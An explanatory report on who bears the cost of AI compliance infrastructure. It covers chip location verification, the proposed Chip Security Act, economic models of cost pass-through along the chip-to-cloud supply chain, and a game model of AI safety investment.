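# Who pays for AI compliance infrastructure, and how the cost affects adoption and evasion

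## What AI compliance infrastructure is and who could pay for it

AI compliance infrastructure is the hardware, software, services and staff that firms and governments use to show that AI developers, their suppliers and their customers follow the rules, or to make them do so. It includes location checks on chips, identity checks on people who rent computing power, and the filters and external tests that AI companies apply to their models. The firms that would have to install it also sell to one another, so the firm that pays first may not be the one that bears the cost in the end.

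The first example is a chip that has to prove which country it is in. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the restriction by buying through other countries. Erich Grunewald, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual route in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. A shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

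A regular check on each chip's location would expose the move, but somebody has to write the software, run the servers, keep the chip reachable and investigate the alarms. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced that cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips must use an Nvidia tool showing where each one is. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free. Nvidia doesn't bill for it separately, but its engineers still had to build it, the cloud companies' staff still have to run it, and next year's chips may cost more as a result.

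### The supply chain

The chain starts with a chip designer, which pays a manufacturer, usually the Taiwanese company TSMC, to make its chips. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro mounts the chips in racks with memory, cooling and ordinary processors. A cloud provider buys the servers, installs them in data centres and rents out computing time. (Newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips are called neoclouds.) An AI lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic uses that computing time to train models and sells access to them. A business customer builds the model into a product, such as a legal research service, and a user, such as a lawyer, pays for a subscription.

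Each of these pays the one before it. A cost to the chip designer can be passed on all the way to the lawyer, unless a seller along the way absorbs it. Some firms fill several of these roles at once. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models, so part of its chain has no market prices.

Most of the mechanisms in dispute are embedded mechanisms, meaning compliance functions that the seller builds into the product. The obvious example for a chip is location verification. For a cloud provider, it could be an identity check that every customer must pass before renting, since a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet instead of smuggling one. The US Commerce Department's new remote access rules cover that kind of rental, and Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*.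 A cloud provider can hardly follow such rules without knowing who its customers are. For an AI lab, an embedded mechanism is a filter that screens requests and blocks some, such as those for help with a biological weapon.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why chips get the most attention. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects, and a handful of companies control their production. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected. Besides location reporting, the paper discusses reports on how much computing a training run used, limits on how many chips an owner can link together, and offline licensing, under which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence.

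### How a chip shows what it is and where it is

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate that ties the matching public key to that chip. To check the chip, a server sends it a random number. The chip combines the number with a fingerprint of its software (a short code that changes if anyone alters the software), signs the result with the secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature against the public key and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. The random number is new each time, so a recording of an old reply fails the check.

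This works only while the key stays inside the chip. Anyone who extracts it can imitate the chip from anywhere, which is why O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to physical tampering as an open problem. Attestation alone also can't establish where a chip is, because a genuine chip can sign just as well in Shenzhen as in Kuala Lumpur.

Location verification adds a stopwatch. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical memo that draws on interviews with seven professors, lays out the version that relies on delay:

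1. An operator rents "landmark" servers at known places, with more of them near sensitive borders.
2. The landmarks time messages to one another. Since the operator knows the distances between them, this shows how delay relates to distance on that region's networks.
3. The chip's owner opens the data centre's firewall so that the landmarks can reach the chip.
4. The chip identifies itself with its stored key and certificate. Most AI chips cannot run this exchange alone, so an ordinary processor in the same server relays the signed messages.
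5. Each landmark near the claimed location sends a series of short messages, typically 20, and keeps the fastest round trip.
6. Each landmark converts its fastest time into a maximum distance. The chip must lie in the area where all the resulting circles overlap.
7. The operator repeats the test over hours or days and flags a chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

In step 6, if a signal travels at speed v and the round trip takes time t, the chip is at most v × t / 2 away. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 kilometres away, so a reply over fibre from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

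A smuggler can easily make a chip look farther away than it is, since any detour adds delay, but making it look closer is hard. Virtual private networks and other relays therefore do not help the smuggler. They and ordinary network congestion can cause false alarms, which somebody has to pay to investigate.

Internet routes are indirect, so a limit based only on the speed of light would be too loose to be much use near a border. The memo therefore uses the measurements from step 2 to set a tighter limit, with about 95% of the observed pairs falling below it. The weakness of this method is that a smuggler with a private fibre line could send data faster than ordinary routes allow and exploit the difference. The memo treats this as possible but expensive, and likely to show up in secondary checks. That seems right for a handful of chips, but less certain for a data centre with thousands of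 them.

Researchers have located machines to within about 100 kilometres in Europe using 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the US using 450. That would be precise enough to tell Malaysia from China. However, neither test took place in Southeast Asia, where the smuggling routes run, and the memo acknowledges that accuracy there needs testing. A chip that is switched off cannot respond to a location check, so the scheme also needs to require owners to report chips they resell or retire. Location checks also cannot detect when a Chinese firm rents a chip that stays in Malaysia.

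### Four kinds of cost

Developing the software is a one-time cost to the designer, however many chips it sells. For location verification, this cost could be small. Transformer cites one estimate of under a million dollars for the firmware update. At a million dollars, the cost would be a dollar per chip for a designer that sells a million chips and a thousand dollars per chip for a start-up that sells a thousand.

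The second kind is the per-unit cost of hardware added to every chip, such as a tamper-resistant enclosure or an extra component that holds keys. The third is the recurring cost of use, which covers renting the landmark servers, keeping the firewall open, hosting auditors and investigating false alarms. The chip's owner pays much of this recurring cost, long after the sale.

The fourth kind of cost is lost sales or lost performance, and hardly any estimates of it exist. A chip that slows itself down after a failed check does less work. Foreign customers who distrust a chip that reports its location might buy from Huawei, the Chinese competitor, and Transformer describes this worry as central to Nvidia's reluctance. O'Gara and colleagues argue that location reports could also protect sales. If a government can trust the reports, it has less reason to extend export controls to countries such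 as Malaysia, and the designer keeps customers it would otherwise lose. Both effects are plausible, and which one is larger probably matters more to a chip designer than the other three costs combined, but neither side has the sales data to settle it.

Four terms describe what happens to these costs. Suppose a location check costs a designer $100 per chip.

- Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that the seller recovers through a higher price. If the designer raises its price by $50, pass-through is 0.5.
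- Incidence is the final division of the cost between buyers and sellers, whoever gets the bill first. Here the designer bears $50 and its customer $50, though the designer paid the whole $100 at the start.
- Uptake is the share of eligible products or firms in which the mechanism is present and in use. If 60,000 of 100,000 exported chips answer the landmarks, uptake is 60%, and a chip with the right firmware behind a closed firewall does not count.
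- Evasion is avoiding the requirement by removal, falsification, smuggling or a move to a product or place that it does not cover. Tampering with the firmware is evasion, and so is switching to a chip outside the rule.

Cost affects both adoption and evasion. An owner who finds the check expensive has a reason to leave it off or to pay somebody to defeat it.

### Mandate, subsidy and liability

Governments have three main ways to assign the cost. One is a mandate, which is a legal or contractual duty to include or use a mechanism. Nvidia's new condition for foreign neoclouds is a contractual mandate. A mandate specifies who must act but not who ultimately pays, which depends on the market.

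A subsidy is public money, or a privilege worth money, given for adopting the mechanism. The government could pay a designer to develop tamper-resistant chips, or it could grant faster export licences for chips that carry location verification. Faster licensing costs the treasury almost nothing, but the public bears the risk that the government will relax its controls because of a mechanism that turns out to be weak.

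Liability allocation determines which party pays when harm occurs. A legislature could, for example, make a cloud provider pay damages when a customer uses rented chips for a cyberattack. The provider would then decide for itself which checks to buy and how much to spend on them, given what it might owe. A government can also combine the three, and the main American proposal does so in part.

### The Chip Security Act

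The Chip Security Act would turn location checks on exported AI chips into a legal duty. Its original text, which AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces, gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Later drafts are looser. Representative Bill Huizenga, the lead sponsor in the House, submitted one in June 2026 as a proposed addition to the annual defence bill, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It gives Commerce a year and lets the department choose among several mechanisms:

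- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all the chips;
- ping-based location verification through a landmark server;
- any other mechanism that gives significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

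The company attestations here are statements by people about their stock. They have nothing to do with the signed messages that a chip produces.

Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies, and its choice would decide who pays first. Inspections burden the data centre that hosts them and whoever employs the inspectors. Company attestations need compliance staff, and they suit large American cloud providers, which already control the chips at their own sites from delivery to disposal. A ping-based check first needs work from the chip designer's engineers. The draft does not specify who must pay or exactly who must comply. It attaches the duty to the chip and requires Commerce to seek public comment on which categories of persons the requirement covers. It does exempt factories that make chips to someone else's design.

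Other clauses limit the cost. The draft does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, and its requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States. Commerce could also waive the requirements, after notifying Congress, if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and the draft's other conditions were met. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the March committee version, puts the government's own spending at only $12 million through 2031.

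The draft also contains the beginnings of a subsidy, since it would require Commerce to develop incentives for adoption and report any recommendations for more flexible export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms. A company that breaks the rules faces penalties under existing export law, but the draft makes nobody liable for the damage a diverted chip later causes.

People who want the law have criticized its looser wording. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so an owner could move incriminating items before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the word does appear in the text, and nothing beside it requires surprise. The June draft lets Commerce verify locations in whatever manner it finds appropriate, so the department could still order surprise visits. Rehman's other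 complaint, that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment, is harder to answer. The March 2026 committee text also required the final rule to include a duty to report failed checks, which the June draft makes optional.

The Chip Security Act has support from both parties. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version, and the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists eight Republican and Democratic sponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting such chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) endorsed the bill on similar grounds.

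The chip industry's trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposes the bill. In 2025 it joined the technology lobby group TechNet in calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a technical review first. In March 2026 it described them as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Beijing also objected in July to the plan to put this bill and two other chip measures into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

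Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says the company told him something different in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) summarises the account he gave to the magazine. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster is an interested party recalling a conversation, but his account fits what Nvidia has done since. The tool it now requires foreign neoclouds to use estimates where chips are from communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

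If Foster is right, feasibility is a weak objection, at least for the largest designer, and the disagreement is mainly about lost sales and who bears them. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, notes that Nvidia has softened its opposition to tighter export controls in general. Nvidia now supports a legal basis for the remote access rules, though that does not amount to endorsing this bill.

The Act is not law. The Lobby News lists House passage of the standalone bill as pending, and supporters have focused on adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In July 2026 unnamed sources said the Senate's package of amendments would include it, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), on Senator Banks's website. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, according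 to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the first time for a slate of chip export bills that committee members want in the final package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed the news from Politico. Lawmakers were then still negotiating the package's contents.

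## What economic theory says about how a cost moves along a supply chain

A government could bill either a chip designer or the cloud provider that buys the chip for a location check. In the simplest economic theory, the choice doesn't affect who ultimately bears the cost. *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) credits this principle to the engineer Fleeming Jenkin, who worked it out for taxes in 1871–72. It applies equally to a compliance cost on every unit sold.

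Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 and the check costs $100. If the designer pays for the check, the price might rise to $30,050, leaving the designer $29,950 after that expense. If the cloud provider pays for the check instead, the chip's price falls to $29,950, and the provider again spends $30,050 in total. Buyers care about their total spending and sellers care about what they keep, and both amounts are the same in either case.

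### Pass-through in a competitive market

How the $100 splits depends on whether buyers or sellers can more easily walk away from a sale, which economists measure with two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, εD, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of supply, εS, is the percentage by which the quantity offered for sale rises when sellers receive a 1% higher price.

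Let t be the cost per unit, which the seller pays, and p the price. Buyers want a quantity D(p), and sellers, who keep only p − t, offer S(p − t). The market clears when

D(p) = S(p − t).

Now raise t by a dollar, and call the resulting rise in the price ρ, which is the pass-through. Purchases change by D′ρ, where D′ is the slope of demand. Sellers receive ρ − 1 more per unit (a negative number if ρ is below one), so the quantity on offer changes by S′(ρ − 1). The two changes must match, which gives ρ = S′/(S′ − D′). Converting the slopes into elasticities gives

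ρ = 1 / (1 + εD/εS).

In a competitive market, if demand has an elasticity of 0.5 and supply an elasticity of 2, pass-through is 0.8, so buyers bear $80 of a $100 cost. If the elasticities are reversed, buyers bear $20. Pass-through in such a market cannot exceed one as long as higher prices lead sellers to supply more.

All of this assumes that every seller faces the cost. A single firm in a competitive market cannot pass on a cost that its rivals don't face, because its customers would leave. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, treats the difference between industry-wide and firm-specific costs as fundamental. If an AI rule such as a location check binds Nvidia but not Huawei, pass-through in markets where they compete lies between the industry-wide and firm-specific cases.

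### Sellers with market power

With so few companies making advanced AI chips, the competitive formula is a poor description of that stage. Take the opposite extreme, a designer with no rivals. Its marginal cost, meaning the cost of making one more chip, is a constant c. Demand is linear, so that the designer can sell Q chips at a price of a − bQ. Its profit is (a − bQ − c)Q, which is largest when Q = (a − c)/2b, and the price is then

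p = (a + c)/2.

When c rises by $100, the price rises by $50. Pass-through is one half, however steep the demand line.

The result is very different if demand follows a curve on which a 1% price rise always loses the same percentage of sales, whatever the starting price. The monopolist's most profitable price is then a fixed multiple of its marginal cost, ε/(ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity. If the elasticity is 2, the price is twice the marginal cost. In an example from RBB Economics, a rise in marginal cost from 3 to 4 raises the price from 6 to 8, a pass-through of 200%.

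How much of a cost increase a monopolist passes on depends on how many sales it would lose by raising its price. That depends on the curvature of demand, or how the slope of demand changes as the price rises. Under constant-elasticity demand, the most price-sensitive buyers leave first and those who remain react less to each further dollar, so the monopolist loses fairly few sales even if it raises the price a lot. Under linear demand, it loses the same number of sales with each extra dollar.

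A monopolist's profit falls when its costs rise, even if it raises its price by twice the cost increase. Weyl and Fabinger show that a monopolist bears the whole of a small cost increase, whatever its pass-through rate ρ, and that buyers bear an additional ρ times the increase. The monopolist was already charging its most profitable price, so charging slightly more gains it almost nothing, because the lost sales roughly cancel the extra revenue per chip. If a $100 cost raises the price by $50, buyers and sellers therefore share the losses equally only in a competitive market.

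Most real markets lie between these extremes. Weyl and Fabinger's general formula, published in its final form in 2013, covers the whole range for firms that are alike:

ρ = 1 / [1 + θ/εθ + (εD − θ)/εS + θ/εms]

- θ is the conduct parameter, a measure of market power. It equals the seller's markup as a share of the price, multiplied by the elasticity of market demand. It is 0 under perfect competition and 1 under monopoly. With n equal firms that compete by choosing how much to produce, it is 1/n.
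- (εD − θ)/εS is the competitive ratio of elasticities, adjusted for market power. When marginal cost rises with output, selling fewer chips makes each one cheaper to produce, and that offsets part of the new cost. When marginal cost is constant, εS is infinite and the term disappears.
- θ/εms brings in curvature. The quantity 1/εms equals 1 for linear demand and −1/ε for demand with a constant elasticity ε. The weight θ means that curvature matters less the more competitive the market is.
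- θ/εθ allows competition itself to change as sales shrink. If rivals compete less fiercely at higher prices, this term is negative and pass-through rises. Weyl and Fabinger find this to be typical where each customer picks one product out of several.

The earlier results are special cases. Setting θ to 0 gives the competitive formula. A monopolist with constant marginal cost has ρ = 1/(1 + 1/εms). This equals one half if demand is linear and 2 if demand has a constant elasticity of 2. Four equal chip designers with constant marginal costs and linear demand would have θ = 1/4 and pass on 80% of a cost increase.

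More competition can raise or lower pass-through. In the formula, a fall in θ shrinks the curvature term and enlarges the supply term, and these changes can have opposite effects on pass-through. *Does competition increase pass-through?* (Ritz, 2023) shows that even modestly rising marginal costs can be enough to make pass-through fall as competition increases. The number of firms in a market is therefore not enough to predict how much of a compliance cost they will pass on.

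It is also unclear what θ would be for AI labs, several of which sell strong models. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) treats a lab as the sole supplier to its business customers, on the grounds that many have built their software around one model and would find it costly to switch. It also acknowledges that software that routes each request among competing models weakens this dependence. A lab could therefore be nearly a monopolist when selling to a bank that has spent a year on custom integration, but nearly a price-taker when selling to a programmer who switches models every week.

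### A chipmaker and a cloud provider

Now put two sellers with market power in a row, a chipmaker and a cloud provider. Let the final price P be what customers pay to use one chip over its whole life, and let demand be linear:

P = 60,000 − 0.1Q.

A chip costs c = $20,000 to make, and the cloud provider has no costs besides the chip. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

1. The cloud provider pays w for each chip. It is a monopolist facing linear demand, so it charges P = (60,000 + w)/2 and passes on half of any rise in w.
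2. At that price its customers want Q = 5 × (60,000 − w) chips. This is the demand that the chipmaker faces, and it is also linear.
3. The chipmaker maximizes (w − c) × 5 × (60,000 − w), which gives w = (60,000 + c)/2. It too passes on half.
4. Putting the third result into the first gives P = 45,000 + c/4.

A location check that adds $100 to the cost of each chip then has these effects:

| | Before | After | Change |
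|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of making a chip | $20,000 | $20,100 | +$100 |
| Chip price | $40,000 | $40,050 | +$50 |
| Final price | $50,000 | $50,025 | +$25 |
| Chips sold | 100,000 | 99,750 | −250 |
| Chipmaker's profit | $2,000.0m | $1,990.0m | −$10.0m |
| Cloud provider's profit | $1,000.0m | $995.0m | −$5.0m |
| Customers' surplus | $500.0m | $497.5m | −$2.5m |

(Customers' surplus is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay.)

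The checks cost about $10 million, and the chipmaker loses that much even though it raised its price. Half of its loss comes from earning $50 less on each chip it sells, and the other half from losing 250 sales that would each have made a $20,000 profit. The three groups together lose $17.5 million. The $7.5 million beyond the cost of the checks is the value of the lost sales.

The result would be the same if the cloud provider were billed for the check. The chipmaker would cut its price to $39,950, the provider would pay $100 for the check, and everyone would end up in the same financial position as in the table.

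RBB Economics gives the general rule that overall pass-through is the product of the rates at each stage, which in this example is ½ × ½ = ¼. If one company owned both stages, it would pass on $50 of the $100 to customers. Its final price would still be far lower, at $40,000, because customers would pay a single markup instead of one on top of another. A company such as Google, which designs chips and also rents them out, may therefore pass more of a compliance cost on to its cloud customers than two separate firms would, while still charging them less.

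These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that demand is linear. If the same two monopolists instead face customers whose demand has a constant elasticity of 2, each stage doubles the increase, so a $100 cost raises the chip price by $200 and the final price by $400. The two cases differ only in the assumed shape of the demand curve, which nobody has measured.

The type of contract also affects how much of the cost is passed on. In the example, the chipmaker sets one price per chip and the provider accepts it. If the chipmaker instead charges a fixed fee plus a price per chip equal to its marginal cost, the full $100 goes into the chip price and $50 of it reaches customers, just as in a merged firm. Large cloud companies also bargain. RBB Economics works through a case where the two sides negotiate over both the wholesale and the final price, and the wholesale price ends up between the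 supplier's marginal cost and the final price. With linear demand, the wholesale price rises by the full $100 if the buyer has all the bargaining power, $75 if power is equal, and $50 if the buyer has none. The rise is largest for the strongest buyer because it has already pushed the wholesale price down to cost, leaving the supplier no margin to absorb the increase.

### Sold-out chips, fixed costs and features that buyers want

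Suppose the chipmaker can get only 100,000 chips made this year and could sell them all at $50,000 each. A compliance check that costs $100 per chip changes neither the number of chips nor what buyers will pay, so the price stays the same and the chipmaker absorbs the full $100. In the formula, the elasticity of supply (εS) is zero, so pass-through is also zero. This holds with or without rivals, as long as the chipmaker still wants to sell every chip it has. Whether Nvidia is in this position depends on its order book and its margins.

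A seller that has kept its price below what the market would bear, and rationed its chips through a waiting list, might use a new rule as an occasion to raise the price. A compliance mechanism that uses up scarce capacity also affects prices differently from one that only costs money. If a check slows every chip by 1%, there is 1% less computing power for sale, and buyers will bid up the price of what remains.

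Who bears the cost also depends on where the rule applies. The June draft of the Chip Security Act exempts chips inside the United States, so a chipmaker could avoid the $100 cost by selling at home. It will export a chip only if it earns as much after the cost as it would from an American buyer. Even when total supply is fixed, the supply to foreign buyers is not, so the foreign price has to settle $100 above the domestic one. If exports are a small part of the market, foreign buyers bear nearly all of the cost. The argument that a sold-out chipmaker will absorb the cost is therefore weaker when a rule covers a smaller group of buyers.

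Fixed costs work differently from costs that rise with each chip sold. If the location software costs $10 million to write however many chips use it, the chipmaker in the table still does best by charging $40,000, so its profit falls by $10 million and its customers pay the same price. But a start-up that expected to earn $8 million from its first chip would now stay out of the market, and prices may later rise because θ is higher than it would have been if the start-up had entered. RBB Economics likewise says that fixed costs affect competitive supply only by changing the number of active firms. The review also warns against assuming that firms will leave prices unchanged, since they sometimes raise them to cover fixed costs, and it suggests checking their internal documents.

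The distinction between fixed and marginal costs applies to two of the most common safety measures at AI labs, external tests before release and filters that screen every request. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) describes the economics of selling access to a model as a sunk training cost of between $1 million and $400 million, followed by a marginal cost that depends on chips, memory and energy. An external test is a one-time cost, like training, so it should have little effect on the price per request, and it burdens labs with few customers most. A filter uses computing power on every request, so it raises marginal cost and should raise prices. Even if the two measures cost the same each year, the test could affect how many labs compete, while the filter could affect what users pay.

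In the third case the buyer wants the mechanism. Attestation may help a cloud provider convince its own customers that nobody has tampered with the software on a rented chip. Weyl and Fabinger show that when every buyer's willingness to pay rises by a dollar, the price rises by 1 − ρ. Combine that with the effect of the cost, and a feature that costs k and is worth v to each buyer changes the price by

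ρk + (1 − ρ)v.

If pass-through is one half and a feature costs $100 per chip but is worth $150 to the buyer, the price rises by $125, and the seller and the buyer each gain $25 per chip. If the feature is worth only $40, the price rises by $70 and each side loses $30. Both sides gain whenever the feature's value exceeds its cost, and the elasticities determine only how they share the gain. A faster export licence can work in the same way, by making a chip that carries the mechanism worth more to a buyer who would otherwise wait months for delivery.

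Buyers can also place a negative value on a compliance feature. Suppose foreign buyers would pay $200 less for a chip that reports its location. The price then falls by $50, even though the chip costs $100 more to make, and the seller's margin shrinks by $150. Nvidia is reluctant because it worries about losing sales, and this example shows the same loss of demand as a lower price.

If a feature pays for itself, we would expect sellers to have added it already. When they haven't, the simplest explanation is that they think v is below k. Another is that the feature becomes valuable only once nearly every chip has it. For example, O'Gara and colleagues argue that trustworthy location reports could prevent wider export controls, but one designer's reports would do little to reassure a government about everyone else's chips. A mandate could then leave even the designers better off, which it could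 not do if the feature were unwanted.

### When it does matter who gets the bill

Jenkin's principle assumes that the cost is the same, and that someone actually pays it, no matter who is billed. Slemrod (2008), in *Does It Matter Who Writes the Check to the Government?*, argues that this assumption fails wherever people avoid or evade taxes, which they do in every real tax system. The cost of running the system and the opportunities for cheating both depend on who is billed.

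*Do the Laws of Tax Incidence Hold?* (Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues, 2013) models how tax evasion affects prices. In the basic model, identical fuel retailers owe a tax on each gallon but can hide some of their sales, which takes effort and carries risk. Evasion is profitable, so new retailers enter and compete until the profit is gone. The pump price then rises by only 1 − e/q dollars for each dollar of tax, where e/q is the share of sales that each retailer hides. If they hide 30%, a one-dollar tax adds 70 cents. Moving the tax to a stage of the supply chain where evasion is harder therefore raises the price drivers pay, as the paper also found when it tested this on American diesel taxes.

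By the same reasoning, if cloud providers are required to spend $100 per chip on location checks but skip 30% of them, competition would raise rental prices by only about $70 per chip. A provider that ran every check would lose $30 on each chip, which gives honest firms a reason to leave the market or start cheating. Making the chip designer responsible would prevent some of this evasion, since there are few designers and a regulator can watch them closely, but it would also push more of the cost into prices. So when a mandate appears to cost customers very little, sellers may be absorbing the cost, or many of them may not be complying.

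The principle fails when some parties face higher compliance costs than others, even if everyone is honest. Kopczuk and colleagues include this case in their framework. A designer writes the firmware once, whereas hundreds of cloud providers would each have to build or buy their own version. The $100 cost in the examples would therefore depend on who had to do the work.

The principle also fails when the payer controls the information that the mechanism produces. A tax dollar is worth the same to the treasury whoever sends it, but the value of an inspection can depend on who pays for it. If a data centre hires its own inspector and can replace one who reports missing chips, the inspector has a reason to report none. A government that paid the same inspector the same fee might get a different report, so a theory about dividing the cost is not enough to choose between the two arrangements.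 The company attestations that the Chip Security Act would allow raise the same problem, since a firm's staff would be vouching for the firm's own chips.

Finally, contracts can fix prices for years. RBB Economics notes that a change in a supplier's costs does not reach the buyer until the two sides revise their wholesale terms. If a cloud provider has promised a lab three years of computing time at a set rate and a new rule then requires it to host auditors, the provider pays for this until the contract ends, unless the contract lets it pass on the cost of new regulation. A rule that takes effect quickly therefore leaves more of its early cost with whoever has to pay it first.

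Customers can still bear small compliance costs when firms use round-number prices. A lab that charges $20 a month will not raise its price to $20.07 because of a new filter, but a small cost increase occasionally triggers a large price increase. *Focal pricing constraints and pass through of input cost changes* (2026) proves, in a simple general model of firms restricted to certain prices, such as those ending in 9, that the restriction leaves expected pass-through unchanged. The occasional large price increases offset the many cases in which the price stays the same.

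### What the theory leaves to measurement

Without measured elasticities, the theory allows almost any pass-through rate. In the two-stage example, the same $100 cost raised the final price by $25 or $400, and the rise would be zero if the chipmaker were sold out. RBB Economics warns that an analyst who chooses a demand curve for convenience has largely assumed the pass-through rate too, and reports that few studies have estimated the curvature of demand.

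Weyl and Fabinger are more hopeful about curvature, which they connect to how widely buyers differ in what they would pay. If willingness to pay followed income, the shape of the top of the income distribution would imply a pass-through of between 1.5 and 3 for a monopolist with constant marginal cost. A product that saves every buyer about the same amount of money would have a much lower rate. AI plausibly includes both sorts of product. A tool for routine paperwork looks like the second, while computing time for training frontier models is worth far more to a few buyers than to anyone else. These differences are a reason to expect pass-through rates to vary across the industry, but they aren't enough to estimate the rates.

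The available data on AI demand are more informative about its slope than its curvature. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the units of text that models process) handled by the model marketplace OpenRouter, finds demand inelastic overall. Businesses with critical tasks keep paying high prices, while hobbyists and automated developer pipelines move to cheaper models. Inelastic demand normally suggests high pass-through. But a lab deciding whether to raise its price considers the customers who would switch to other labs as well as those who would stop using AI, and the overall figure leaves out those who would switch.

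Better statistical methods do not always produce a reliable estimate of how demand responds to price. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) tries to estimate how price affects the number of tokens that developers use per unit of output. Developers send their most complex work to the most capable models, which also tend to be expensive, so heavy use coincides with high prices without being caused by them. To get around this, the paper looks for outside events that moved prices without directly changing what developers needed. One such event, linked to the Chinese lab DeepSeek, gives an elasticity of −0.12. A larger set of events gives +0.19, which would mean that developers use more tokens when the price rises, but that set fails a standard test of validity. The paper ends up assuming an elasticity of zero. Tokens per request among coding agents also rose from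 41,000 in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, so any estimate would describe a market that has since changed.

Pass-through is even harder to analyze along a full supply chain. *Multi-Dimensional Pass-Through and Welfare Measures under Imperfect Competition* (Adachi and Fabinger, 2018) extends the general formula to many kinds of regulation but leaves industries with several stages for future research. Weyl and Fabinger sketch the multi-stage case, in which each additional stage makes pass-through depend on a finer detail of final demand: first its slope, then its curvature, then how the curvature changes. Nobody is likely to measure all of these for a chain that runs from a chip designer to a lawyer's subscription. It is more practical to study how prices changed after an existing rule raised costs, as economists have done with emissions controls.

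## Formal models of safety spending and liability between AI suppliers and their customers

The pass-through formulas divide a cost of known size. For most safety work, a firm also chooses how much to spend, and its choice depends on who benefits.

Suppose an AI lab could spend $2 million to make its model less likely to give bad legal advice. Ten companies build products on the model, and each would save $300,000 in refunds, lawsuits and lost reputation. The total savings of $3 million exceed the cost, so the work should be done. But if bargaining over fees gives the lab only half of its customers' savings, it would receive $1.5 million for work that costs $2 million, so it won't do it. No single customer would spend $2 million to save $300,000 either. The ten could pool their money, but each would prefer to let the other nine pay.

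### One supplier and several competing customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, turns this problem into a game. One supplier provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The model lowers each firm's production costs, but its mistakes cost the firm money, and the supplier bears none of that harm directly. The game has four steps:

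1. The supplier enters the market and decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each firm bargains with the supplier over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add itself.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

Everyone foresees the later steps. A firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b/N^β, with N = k + n^ρ.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive the mistakes that remain after training are, and β measures how quickly training reduces them. N is the effective amount of safety training. The firm contributes k examples and the supplier contributes n. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the supplier's general examples fit a particular firm's task less well than the firm's own. If ρ is 0.5, a million examples from the supplier are worth a thousand of the firm's own, but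 they help every firm.

In the bargaining step, each pair splits the gain from its own deal and takes the other deals as given. The supplier's bargaining power, φ, is the share of the gain it would get if the fee did not reduce the firm's sales. A subscription fee, which in this model is a lump sum on top of the supplier's running costs, comes close to that. A fee per token raises the firm's cost per sale, so the firm sells less and loses business to its rivals. With five firms, moderately similar products and equal bargaining power, the supplier in Tsoy's model captures 50 cents of each dollar of its customers' gain through subscriptions and about 43 cents through token fees. It therefore spends more on safety under subscriptions.

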